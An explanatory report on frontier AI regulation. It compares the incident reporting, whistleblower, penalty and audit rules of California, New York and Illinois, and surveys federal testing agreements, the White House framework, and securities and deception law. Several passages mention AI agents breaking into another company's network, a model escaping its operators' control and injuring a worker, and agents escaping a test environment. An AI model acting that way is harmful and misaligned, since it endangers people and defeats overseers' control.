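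Cal OES runs an online portal for developers and the public through the state's cybersecurity center. Its page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains that users can submit incident reports and internal-use summaries confidentially. The page does not give the number of reports received.

Legislators questioned the agency at a joint hearing on August 10, 2026. The agenda, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also lists Anthropic, OpenAI and the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the July break-in by OpenAI agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Mission Local's account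 does not give the number of reports either.

Even a confirmed count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious had happened, that incidents fell outside the definition, or that companies failed to report them. CalMatters (2025) reported in December that only three of the 13 companies in a recent study by Stanford researchers regularly produced incident reports.

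Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will have to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. If the state receives reports only of injuries and extreme deception, it will miss most of the warnings that come before them.

### Who counts as a protected whistleblower

Employees may be the state's best source on what companies leave out of their disclosures. Their whistleblower protection depends on what they report and, in some cases, on their job.

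California already had a general whistleblower law, which also covers violations of SB 53. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate it. For example, a marketing employee could report that the company had skipped a safety test promised in its framework. The employee would need reasonable cause to believe this, but not proof.

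SB 53 adds protection for employees who report a danger that may not violate any law. It protects only "covered employees," those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. For example, a member of the safety team could report that a model seemed able to help terrorists make a pathogen, even if the company had fully followed its framework. A marketing employee would not have the same protection.

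It is unclear how many people the whistleblower protections cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that they could cover only staff who work on catastrophic risks, or everyone with some responsibility for information security. The broader reading has support in the text, because the whistleblower sections use their own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft of model weights that causes property damage, even if nobody is hurt. These sections also cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

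Covered employees may take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate. The law does not expressly protect someone who goes to a journalist, even in an emergency.

Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except for anyone accused of wrongdoing. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a company could often work out who had made a report, especially if only a small group had access to the channel, and that the law does not explicitly forbid it from trying.

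The institute also says that the outside channels have no confidentiality requirement, which seems too broad. The California State Assembly analysis describes an existing rule that the attorney general's whistleblower hotline must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, and SB 53 lets covered employees use that hotline.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues and award attorney's fees if the employee wins. These remedies should deter companies more than the state's fine for retaliation, which the institute puts at up to $10,000 per violation.

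### The dispute over the late amendments

San Francisco Public Press reports that earlier drafts of SB 53 extended whistleblower protections to contractors, board members and corporate officers, but that amendments made between September 2 and September 5, 2025, limited the new protections to employees in safety roles. The governor's working group had recommended covering contractors and third parties.

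The exclusion of contractors is a serious gap because AI companies often hire them to look for dangerous behavior in models. Similarly, Ganz and Koch argue that outside evaluation organizations may be better placed than employees to judge a model frankly, but that a nondisclosure agreement can prevent them from taking concerns to a regulator. Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer might argue that some contractors count as employees, but a worker deciding whether to speak up could hardly rely on that.

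Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower whistleblower protections to San Francisco Public Press. AI companies had told the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that insiders might reveal proprietary information. Gandhi said that if the protections covered too many people, more people might use them unfairly, and that the sponsors were trying to balance public safety against the companies' trade secrets.

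Concern about trade secrets does not justify much of the narrowing of SB 53's whistleblower protections. The law protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, and covered employees' reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests. Extending the same protections to contractors would not have given them a right to publish secrets. It could have produced more complaints, some unfounded, and the state would have needed staff who could identify those.

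Wiener called the law a bold new step because it protects employees who report unsafe practices that may be legal. San Francisco Public Press pointed out that federal aviation, motor vehicle and railroad laws already protected such reports, and that they also cover contractors. Wiener's description is more accurate when the law is compared with California's general whistleblower law, which had covered only reports of legal violations.

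Under SB 53, an employee can report a false safety statement or a broken framework commitment before anyone is hurt, and a catastrophic risk is by definition something that has not happened yet. The article is therefore wrong to claim that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the outlet that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The statute requires reasonable cause rather than proof, but her concern is still partly justified, because an employee who fears a disaster must judge whether it could hurt more than 50 people in a single incident, and a mistake could end the employee's career.

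It is also unclear what the state would do with a warning. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless the company has broken a law. Expertise was another problem when the law passed. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by Koch's own organization, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, in which every respondent from a frontier laboratory had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. The article does not give the number of respondents. By November 2025 the attorney general's office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert.

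### How large the penalties are

Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties. The court sets the amount according to the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each one. A large frontier developer can face a penalty for any of these violations:

- failing to publish or send a required document, or providing one that does not comply
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement
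- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to follow its own framework

SB 53's penalty section does not cover smaller frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that concealed a fatal loss of control would violate the law's reporting rule but could not be fined under it. The attorney general might still be able to use another law, since SB 53 leaves existing duties and remedies in place.

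Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million late in the process. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. The table compares SB 53's fixed maximum with the EU's 3% for companies of different sizes:

| Yearly revenue | SB 53 maximum per violation | Share of revenue | 3% of revenue |
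|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 million | 0.2% | $15 million |
| $5 billion | $1 million | 0.02% | $150 million |
| $50 billion | $1 million | 0.002% | $1.5 billion |

SB 53's maximum penalty is fixed at $1 million per violation, so it becomes less of a deterrent as a company grows. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. California would have to prove 1,500 violations, and win the maximum for each, for the penalties to equal 3% of that revenue.

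Total penalties could still be much higher than $1 million, depending on how courts count violations. The statute does not specify whether a company that releases a model without a transparency report commits one violation or a new one each day until it publishes the report. If the report were 100 days late, the maximum penalty would be $1 million on the first reading and $100 million on the second. Even a $1 million penalty might matter less to a company than the evidence that would come out in court, or the loss of customers who had relied on its safety claims.

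### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, the attorney general was not publicly known to have sought penalties under SB 53. Employees can bring their own suits over retaliation. The discussion of xAI's safety frameworks below covers a former engineer's suit against the company.

The closest the state has come to enforcing SB 53 is its November 2026 suit against OpenAI over the July break-in. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) summarizes the allegation: OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. That summary does not mention SB 53. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes the case as one about public nuisance and deceptive safety claims, neither of which depends on whether the break-in met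 SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

The attorney general can also investigate before suing. In late September, the office subpoenaed OpenAI and said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A subpoena can compel a company to hand over internal records that SB 53 does not require it to publish or send to Cal OES.

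## How New York's and Illinois's laws differ from California's

New York and Illinois took most of their laws' text from California's SB 53, including the definitions of a frontier model and catastrophic risk, so a company that complies in California already does much of what the other two states require. Both laws differ from SB 53 by making large frontier developers register, giving every frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and setting a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations. New York also lets a state office add disclosure duties by regulation, and Illinois requires outside audits.

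### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53. It would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It would also have required them to publish a "safety and security protocol," the counterpart of California's framework. The original text gave companies 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division (reproduced by Counsel Stack).

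Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its entire text with California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how she and the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, compromised through a chapter amendment. In this procedure, the governor signs the original bill and legislative leaders introduce a second one with the agreed changes.

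The two-step procedure makes it easy to mistake what the law requires. On December 19, 2025, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) announced the signing and described the safety protocols in the original text, although Hochul and the legislature had already agreed to change it. Some early law-firm summaries also describe that text. On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed the second bill, S. 8828, which repealed the original article and replaced it, so companies must follow the amended version published by the New York State Senate (2026).

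The amendment dropped the ban on risky releases and replaced the protocol with a California-style framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it also replaced the computing-power test for a large developer with the same $500 million revenue threshold that California uses. It cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a first violation can cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline in nearly the same words.

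The amendment also moved the start date to January 1, 2027. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, around March 19, 2026. Hochul signed the amendment eight days later, so the stricter original seems to have been in force for about a week, probably with no practical effect.

The removal of the ban on risky releases matters most. Hochul's objection had some merit, because a company needs to know how much risk is too much before it can obey such a ban. But the amendment left each company to write its own limit, as California does, instead of setting a clearer one. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in July 2026 that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks, and this is true of the New York and Illinois statutes.

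New York's framework requirement is still slightly stricter than California's. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten subjects, while SB 53 requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. Two bland sentences on a subject would be harder to defend in New York, although New York's act does not define how much detail is enough.

### New York's oversight office

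California assigned AI reports to an existing emergency services agency. New York created an office for them within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. EconoTimes gives the new office's name as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT.

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with this office and has paid its share of the office's costs. This looks like a license, but the act does not provide for the office to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The statement covers:

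- the company's legal identity, business names, and principal and New York offices
- its owners
- three contacts, the first of whom must answer government inquiries about the act

The ownership rules are stricter for private companies. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it only has to list owners with 50% or more, so a company with widely spread shares may have none to list. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model changes.

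The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. The New York and Illinois lists will be the first official record of which companies consider themselves large frontier developers. If a major AI company is not listed, outsiders will know that it either believes the law does not cover it or has failed to register.

It is less clear whether the public will see who owns the companies. New York's act keeps the contact details off the published list but has no similar rule for ownership. Its exemption from the state's public records law covers incident reports and internal-use assessments but does not mention disclosure statements. A journalist might therefore be able to obtain one through a records request, subject to the usual exceptions for confidential business information.

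The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information, which adds up to $365,000 over a full year. It can also collect any share of the office's costs that the company hasn't paid. The attorney general may be able to seek more, since the act separately allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first failure to send a required document.

Companies pay a fee to cover "pro rata" shares of the cost of running the law, and this fee could be larger than the fine. The act does not specify whether companies split the cost equally or by size. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies registered, equal shares would be $1 million each. California's law has no such fee, so its agencies depend on the ordinary state budget.

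The office may write regulations to carry out the act. It may also consider new reporting and publication requirements if it decides they would promote safety and transparency. These could cover information gathered after a critical safety incident, for example by requiring a company to explain a month later what caused the incident and what the company had changed. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power, so California would probably need new legislation to add such requirements.

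New York's office also has more authority over existing reports. A company needs the office's agreement to change the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas California requires only written notice. The office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general.

The office's known steps so far are administrative. In September, Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire. The registration portal opened on November 10, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use it.

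Hochul also said in September that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch," according to Spangler. The office may not be able to require one on its own, because its express power to go beyond the act concerns reporting and publication, while a shutdown requirement would govern how companies design their models. The legislature could require one, but that would revive one of the most disputed parts of California's failed SB 1047.

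New York's law is weaker than California's in one important respect, because it has no whistleblower section. Employees must rely on the state's general employment laws, and the act does not require companies to run an anonymous reporting channel. The act also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities engaged in academic research on AI models, as well as Empire AI, a research consortium.

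### Illinois and outside audits

The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk SLG. Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), most duties, including registration, transparency reports and incident reports, start on January 1, 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit start a year later.

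Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A company that crosses the revenue threshold after this duty begins has 90 days before the duty applies to it. Advocates also sought mandatory audits in California and New York, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the requirement did not survive in either state.

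The Illinois statute requires the auditor to have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the results. The developer must provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may protect secrets by making the auditor read documents on its premises or by restricting notes and copies.

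The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, the agency that administers most of the law.

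A company's framework might promise that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. If the company released a model without that test, an auditor who found the omission would record a material deviation, and the attorney general could then seek a penalty because the company had broken its own framework. If the framework had promised only "appropriate" testing, the auditor might have nothing to report.

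The audit required by Illinois's law is narrower than the "independent inspections of AI systems" described in the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The auditor checks whether the company has met the statute's requirements and followed its own framework, but does not have to test a model or judge whether the company's risk thresholds are sensible. The audit also excludes the separate section on incident reports, although the auditor would examine how well the company followed its own procedures for handling incidents.

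Even so, Illinois's yearly review is the largest improvement on SB 53 in either state's law. Someone with access to internal records must look for broken promises and put the findings in writing, whereas California has no routine check for them.

The reliability of those findings will depend on the auditors. The company chooses and pays its auditor, and the act does not require it to change auditors periodically, so an auditor that wants to keep its client has some reason to be lenient. The state does not license auditors. The act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," but does not identify any standards for frontier AI.

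Illinois officials may see no more of the report than the public does. They can request access, but the act lets the company make the same redactions as in its published documents. The attorney general could presumably demand the full text in an investigation. The company must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward.

The act requires a company to hire an auditor every year starting in 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public may not see the first reports until 2029.

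Illinois also protects more whistleblowers than California. Its special protections for safety staff resemble SB 53's, but its general Whistleblower Act already covers any employee who in good faith tells a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Act therefore protects a marketing employee who reports a dangerous but legal practice to an agency, while California's new protections do not. SB 315 adds protection for employees who disclose violations of the AI law. This clause does not specify a recipient, so it might cover disclosures to journalists, but courts have not yet interpreted it.

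All three states let companies follow an equivalent federal rule in place of state requirements. In California and New York, the substitution covers incident reporting. In Illinois, it can cover the whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires comparable independent audits. Illinois also bars its cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

### The three laws compared

AEI describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table shows the main differences within that common structure.

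| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Fee for large developers | None | Share of the state's costs | Share of the state's costs |
| Recipient of incident reports | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
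| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Change to the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries | Company notifies the state | Office must agree | Agency must agree |
| Transparency report | Standard contents | Same as California | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Yearly outside audit | None | None | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
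| Express power to add reporting duties by regulation | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| State's first annual report on incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

New York and Illinois also copied the gap in California's law that leaves smaller frontier developers outside the main penalty provisions.

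### A release and an incident in February 2027

Suppose a large frontier developer releases a new model nationwide on Monday, February 1, 2027, and a customer in Ohio uses it to direct warehouse robots. At 9 a.m. on Monday, February 8, the developer learns that the model's operators have lost control of it and that a robot has injured a worker. A loss of control that causes bodily injury is a critical safety incident under California, New York and Illinois law, and none of the three states' reporting duties requires the injury to happen in that state.

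The developer's duties would fall due as follows:

- By January 1, it files disclosure statements in New York and Illinois and pays any fees due. It already has a published framework because of California's law. New York now requires one too, but Illinois does not until 2028.
- By the time of the release on February 1, it publishes a transparency report. One document can serve all three states if the risk summaries are machine-readable, as Illinois requires.
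- By 9 a.m. on February 9, it alerts an appropriate authority, such as the local police, if it has discovered that the model still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All three laws set this 24-hour deadline, and one alert could probably satisfy them all.
- By 9 a.m. on February 11, it reports the incident to New York's office, the Illinois agency and the Illinois attorney general.
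- By February 23, it reports the incident to Cal OES.

The reports must contain almost the same information, so the developer would gain little by waiting another 12 days to file in California. The shorter deadlines elsewhere may therefore lead developers to report to Cal OES sooner.

The deadlines could be harder to calculate if the facts were uncertain. If the developer had good reason on February 8 to believe that it had lost control of the model, but its lawyers reached a formal conclusion only on February 12, its Illinois deadline would still be February 11, because Illinois starts the 72 hours when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief. New York's act starts them at that point "or" when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The developer might argue that its New York deadline was February 15, though this reading would let it delay a report by delaying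 its own decision.

By default, the developer also sends each state a summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months. If New York and Illinois count the three months from the day their laws take effect, the first summaries there would be due around the start of April.

If the developer concealed the incident from all three states, the penalties for a single first violation in each would total at most $3 million. For a later violation in each, the total could reach $7 million, or 0.014% of $50 billion in yearly revenue.

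The public might learn about the injury from the worker or the press, but the reports to the states would stay confidential. California and New York would include the incident in anonymized, aggregated reports due from January 2028, nearly 11 months later. Illinois would have until January 2029 to do the same.

### Bills that follow or depart from the model

Bills in other states mostly build on the same structure. CSIS counts Michigan's H.B. 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630 as part of an emerging consensus that developers should publish and implement safety frameworks. Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, wrote the Michigan bill, which also includes audits and whistleblower protections. Support for such laws therefore extends beyond the Democrats who govern California, New York and Illinois.

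A second Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, introduced in February 2026), would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Under SB 315, by contrast, publishing safety documents does not relieve a company of liability under other laws.

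A New York bill, S. 10456, would tighten the rules for companies already covered by requiring the new office to set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk." The New York State Senate lists the bill as in committee. It would restore part of what the March amendment removed, because the state would again have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

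## What federal law requires today

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to publish safety information about a frontier model. CSIS found no federal framework for frontier AI in its review up to June, and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was still at an impasse in late September. The federal government tests models by agreement with their developers and presses companies to make promises. Older laws on securities and deceptive business practices also apply to some of what companies tell the public about safety.

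### The reporting duty that ended in 2025

The federal government once imposed a reporting duty on AI developers, which lasted about a year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or intended to train, the most powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defense. The main threshold was 10^26 operations. CSIS notes that it inspired the thresholds in later state bills.

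Companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how they protected both from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. For models trained mostly on biological sequence data, the reporting threshold was only 10^23 operations. Anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster also had to report it.

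The order did not require companies to publish any of this. It resembled the confidential reporting requirements in SB 53 but required more disclosure. California does not require a company to tell the state that it has started a training run, and Cal OES receives only summaries of risk assessments.

The White House (2024) announced in July that agencies had finished everything the order required in its first 270 days. In September the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Trump did not need Congress to end the duty because it rested on an executive order, whereas a governor could not revoke a statute such as SB 53.

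### CAISI's testing agreements

Under agreements with CAISI, developers now provide some of the information that the 2023 order had required. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the center renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

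The agreements cover tests before and after a model's release (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers can supply versions with reduced safeguards, and some of the work takes place in classified settings. Testers want weaker safeguards because they can learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. That knowledge matters because someone who stole the model's weights might be able to remove the refusals.

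By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that developers had not released. Officials may therefore know about capabilities that the public could learn about only from them. CAISI published its tests of DeepSeek's models in 2025, but in November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. MeriTalk had quoted the center's newly appointed director, Chris Fall, only six months earlier.

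Some of this may reach the public through developers' transparency reports, if developers count CAISI as a third-party evaluator. Readers would then have the developer's summary of the government's work but no government account to compare it with.

A developer can decline to take part or withhold a model from CAISI, and the agreements do not let CAISI stop a release. But it is a federal crime to knowingly make a material false statement to a federal agency, even in a voluntary program. A company therefore could not lawfully submit a weaker model to CAISI and pass it off as the version it planned to sell.

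The center's independence is also in doubt. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The center has also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. If its evaluators depend on an administration that wants rapid releases, a favorable result will be less convincing, particularly when outsiders cannot read it.

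### The White House's unpublished framework

The newer federal scheme comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The White House published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and defense, and a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to the strongest models.

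The order calls these "covered frontier models," but it defines them differently from the state laws. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities rather than the computing power used to train them. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot determine which models are covered.

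Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners." Press accounts often describe this as 30 days before public release, which could come much later. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks on October 1 and to everyone else on November 1, the government's access would start no earlier than September 1. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory license or approval requirement.

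The framework was ready by its August 1 deadline. But the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the draft on August 4 with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reports that more than ten companies attended and that Google was also among them (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

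Attending that meeting did not commit a company to the framework, so these lists do not show who has joined. According to Gao, the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. Presidential advisers told the companies that the government would not, for now, ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models. This leaves out models that nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

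The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public records law, and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

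There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret, since developers could train a model to do well on published test questions and a detailed list of dangerous cyber skills might help attackers. Those reasons apply less clearly to the names of participating companies or the rules on how officials may use what they learn. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith."

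### How voluntary the federal schemes are

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the June order as "voluntary in form." Events later that month suggest that cooperation may be less voluntary in practice. On June 12 the government issued an export control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked people who were not U.S. citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Forlini reports that this effectively took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until Anthropic had worked with the government to strengthen their security. According to Gao, at the end of June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case.

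Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gao that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. This seems right for models that officials already worry about. It means that the government can obtain a great deal of safety information without a disclosure law, but the public gains no right to see it. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used and why it had restricted Anthropic's exports. They wanted Congress to set open rules instead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, however, had all praised the June order, according to Fortune (2026).

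On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a set of promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Trump called it "morally binding," and Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The companies have since agreed that by December 31, 2026, they will hire outside auditors and announce a timeline for technical safety controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). As under Illinois's law, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

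A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has also told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). A company that ignored the demand would not break the law, though after June it might reasonably worry about its next release.

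### Securities law and safety risks

Securities law does require publication, but for the benefit of investors. A company that offers shares to the public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describing the material factors that make the investment risky. Afterward it must file annual and quarterly reports. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

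Anthropic's 2026 prospectus is an example of disclosure under securities law. It warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims," according to a Reuters report cited by Duball, and said that errors, misalignment or security exploits in autonomous models could have real-world consequences. Investors can learn from this general warning that the company sees a danger and expects it might be costly, but researchers can't learn which tests a model failed. Securities law has no list of required safety subjects like the ten in SB 53.

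The greater limitation is that harm to the public counts only to the extent that it could affect the company's value. When an event is uncertain, courts weigh its probability against its likely size in light of the company's whole business. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that a disaster will cost it $20 billion in liability. The expected loss is $20 million, or 0.004% of the company's value. A court would not rely on that figure alone, but it shows how a risk can matter far more to potential victims than to shareholders. The effect may be stronger in a large group such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, or SpaceX, which owns xAI, because the AI risk is smaller relative to the whole business.

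Securities law can require disclosure of some events that SB 53 doesn't cover. A rule the SEC adopted in 2023 requires a public company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A public company might therefore have to tell investors about a theft of its most valuable model weights, even if nobody was hurt. The rule concerns attacks that endanger the company's own systems or data, so it generally would not cover a case in which a developer's AI agents broke into another company's network but left the developer's systems unharmed.

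Investors and the SEC can also sue over misleading statements, including ones outside formal filings. In 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds, partly over a statement on its website about its security practices. The agency alleged that employees knew the statement was false. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 but let the claim about the website statement proceed. The SEC dropped the suit in November 2025, before the claim reached trial. The same reasoning could apply to statements in a frontier AI framework.

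Another line of cases concerns companies that describe a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Alphabet warned in its filings that security flaws could hurt its business after staff had found one that exposed users' data on the Google+ social network. A federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle. By the same reasoning, a developer could mislead investors by warning that its agents might escape their test environment while concealing that they already had. The settlement was 350 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, so the threat of a shareholder suit may deter a public company more than that penalty does.

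Securities law requires less of companies that have not offered shares to the public. They do not have to publish a prospectus or regular reports, though the ban on fraud still covers their private share sales. Whether a company is public or private, investors who sue for fraud usually have to show that it made a false or misleading statement. Silence about a test is not enough unless it makes something else the company told them misleading.

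### Deception law and safety promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act on behalf of customers under the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Under the test the agency has used since 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

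A developer could break this law by publishing results of tests it never ran, or by promising that an outside laboratory would examine every model while knowing that it had no such arrangement. The law could apply even if no statute requires the promise, so it could cover the September accord as well as a company's older safety policies. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises this way.

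In November 2024 the FTC used this power against Evolv Technologies, which sold AI weapons scanners to schools, for allegedly exaggerating how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. The settlement barred unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. A customer can test a scanner by carrying a knife through it, but has no comparable way to check whether an AI developer followed its own procedure before deciding to release a model.

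Proving that a claim mattered to customers could also be difficult. A bank that chose a model because of its published security tests would have a good argument that the tests affected its decision, but someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals may never have heard of the developer's threshold for biological weapons. SB 53 avoids much of this difficulty by making it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework, whether or not any customer relied on the framework.

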